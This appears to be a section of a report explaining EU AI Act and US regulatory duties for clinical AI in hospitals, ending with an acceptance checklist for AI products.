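### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess that device.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This is a weak requirement, given how often trained physicians followed wrong advice in the experiments.

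Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance, and suppliers must, where appropriate, guard against data poisoning and deceptive inputs.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the organizations that use a system, such as hospitals. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure any input they control is relevant. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately.

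In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, changing when these three articles apply but not their wording. They apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from August 2, 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the regulations on medical devices and on diagnostic tests, so the later date applies to medical devices. The law firm Freshfields and the industry association MedTech Europe, in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, interpret the amendment the same way.

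Annex III also covers systems for triaging emergency patients. Under the amended Act, the supplier of a triage system that is also a medical device should follow the assessment procedure for devices, but the Act doesn't specify which date applies. A hospital that uses such a system should plan for the earlier date or get legal advice.

A product already on the market by August 2028 is exempt from these rules until its design changes significantly, so stroke software that a hospital buys in 2027 could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030.

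The amendments could also weaken suppliers' duties. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. This power doesn't extend to hospitals' duties, which are in Article 26. The Commission has separately proposed revising device law to make it the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

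Another amendment lets products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This will rarely help suppliers of clinical AI, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the medical device regulations.

Article 4 already applies, including to AI systems that aren't high-risk, such as a program that only drafts letters. It used to require suppliers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 27, 2026, it has required them to take measures that support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and the European Union states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

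### US security and reporting duties

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer that seeks FDA clearance or approval for such a device must have a plan to find and fix vulnerabilities, must provide updates, and must list the device's software components. The section took effect in 2023 and doesn't apply to older devices unless the manufacturer submits a new application for them. It places no duties on hospitals, but they can ask for the component list and the update plan before they buy a device.

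Under the Medical Device Reporting rules, a hospital must report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to. The report goes to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of the hospital becoming aware of the death. The hospital must report a serious injury to the manufacturer within the same period, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They have five working days if the danger calls for urgent action.

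Hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. A suppressed stroke alert that a radiologist caught in time could therefore go unreported, even though the same failure might harm a patient at another hospital. Staff can report such cases voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch program, and the hospital should tell the manufacturer, which has its own duty to assess them. These rules cover only devices, so they may not apply to an LLM that summarizes charts.

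### US transparency rules for health-record software

Until the end of 2026, federal certification gave hospitals a right to some facts about the AI in their record systems. The rules, finalized in late 2023, required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, such as the intended use, out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers also had to disclose who had developed and funded the tool, information that Practice Fusion's customers lacked.

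A new rule, HTI-5, removes all of these requirements, along with those for managing the risks of predictive tools. It appeared on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28 (Legal 500, *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). The government proposed the cuts to reduce burdens and costs for developers and providers. Before the rule was final, The Regulatory Review objected that the cuts would weaken oversight just as clinical AI was spreading.

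National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that the privacy and security criteria remain and that developers may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law. For most hospitals, the contract is now the practical way to get this information. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, but a small clinic may have to accept what the developer offers.

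### Acceptance checklist

The hospital should start using an AI product only after a named person who doesn't work for the supplier has seen the evidence for every line. If a line doesn't apply, that person should write down why.

| Before the product goes live | Evidence |
|---|---|
| ☐ Staff know what every result and every blank means | List of screens, with the likely misreadings |
| ☐ "Nothing found" and "not analyzed" look different | Screenshots from the live settings |
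| ☐ The hospital knows how often the product is wrong on its own patients | Local results, with misses and false alarms separate |
| ☐ The hospital has estimated how often users accept errors | Decisions on the same cases with and without AI |
| ☐ The order of work suits the task | Written steps, with a rule for disagreements |
| ☐ Somebody has traced every point where a result could change | Map with named accounts and suppliers |
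| ☐ Altered scans and planted instructions have little effect, or cause a warning | Results of technical tests on this version |
| ☐ Staff can reconstruct any result | One result from last month, rebuilt from the log |
| ☐ Typical users have worked with it in realistic conditions | Test report for each user group, with every serious error fixed and retested |
| ☐ Users have passed the product's own training | Scores on right and wrong results |
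| ☐ The contract covers funding, intended use, training data, changes and old versions | Signed clauses |
| ☐ Auditors will check accepted results, overrides and blanks | Sample sizes, dates and a named auditor |
| ☐ Somebody can switch it off at any hour, and care can continue | Record of a night rehearsal |
| ☐ The hospital knows what it must report, to whom and how fast | One page of contacts and deadlines |
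| ☐ The hospital has set limits for stopping | Written limits, such as a serious accepted error or an unexplained change in the number of flags |
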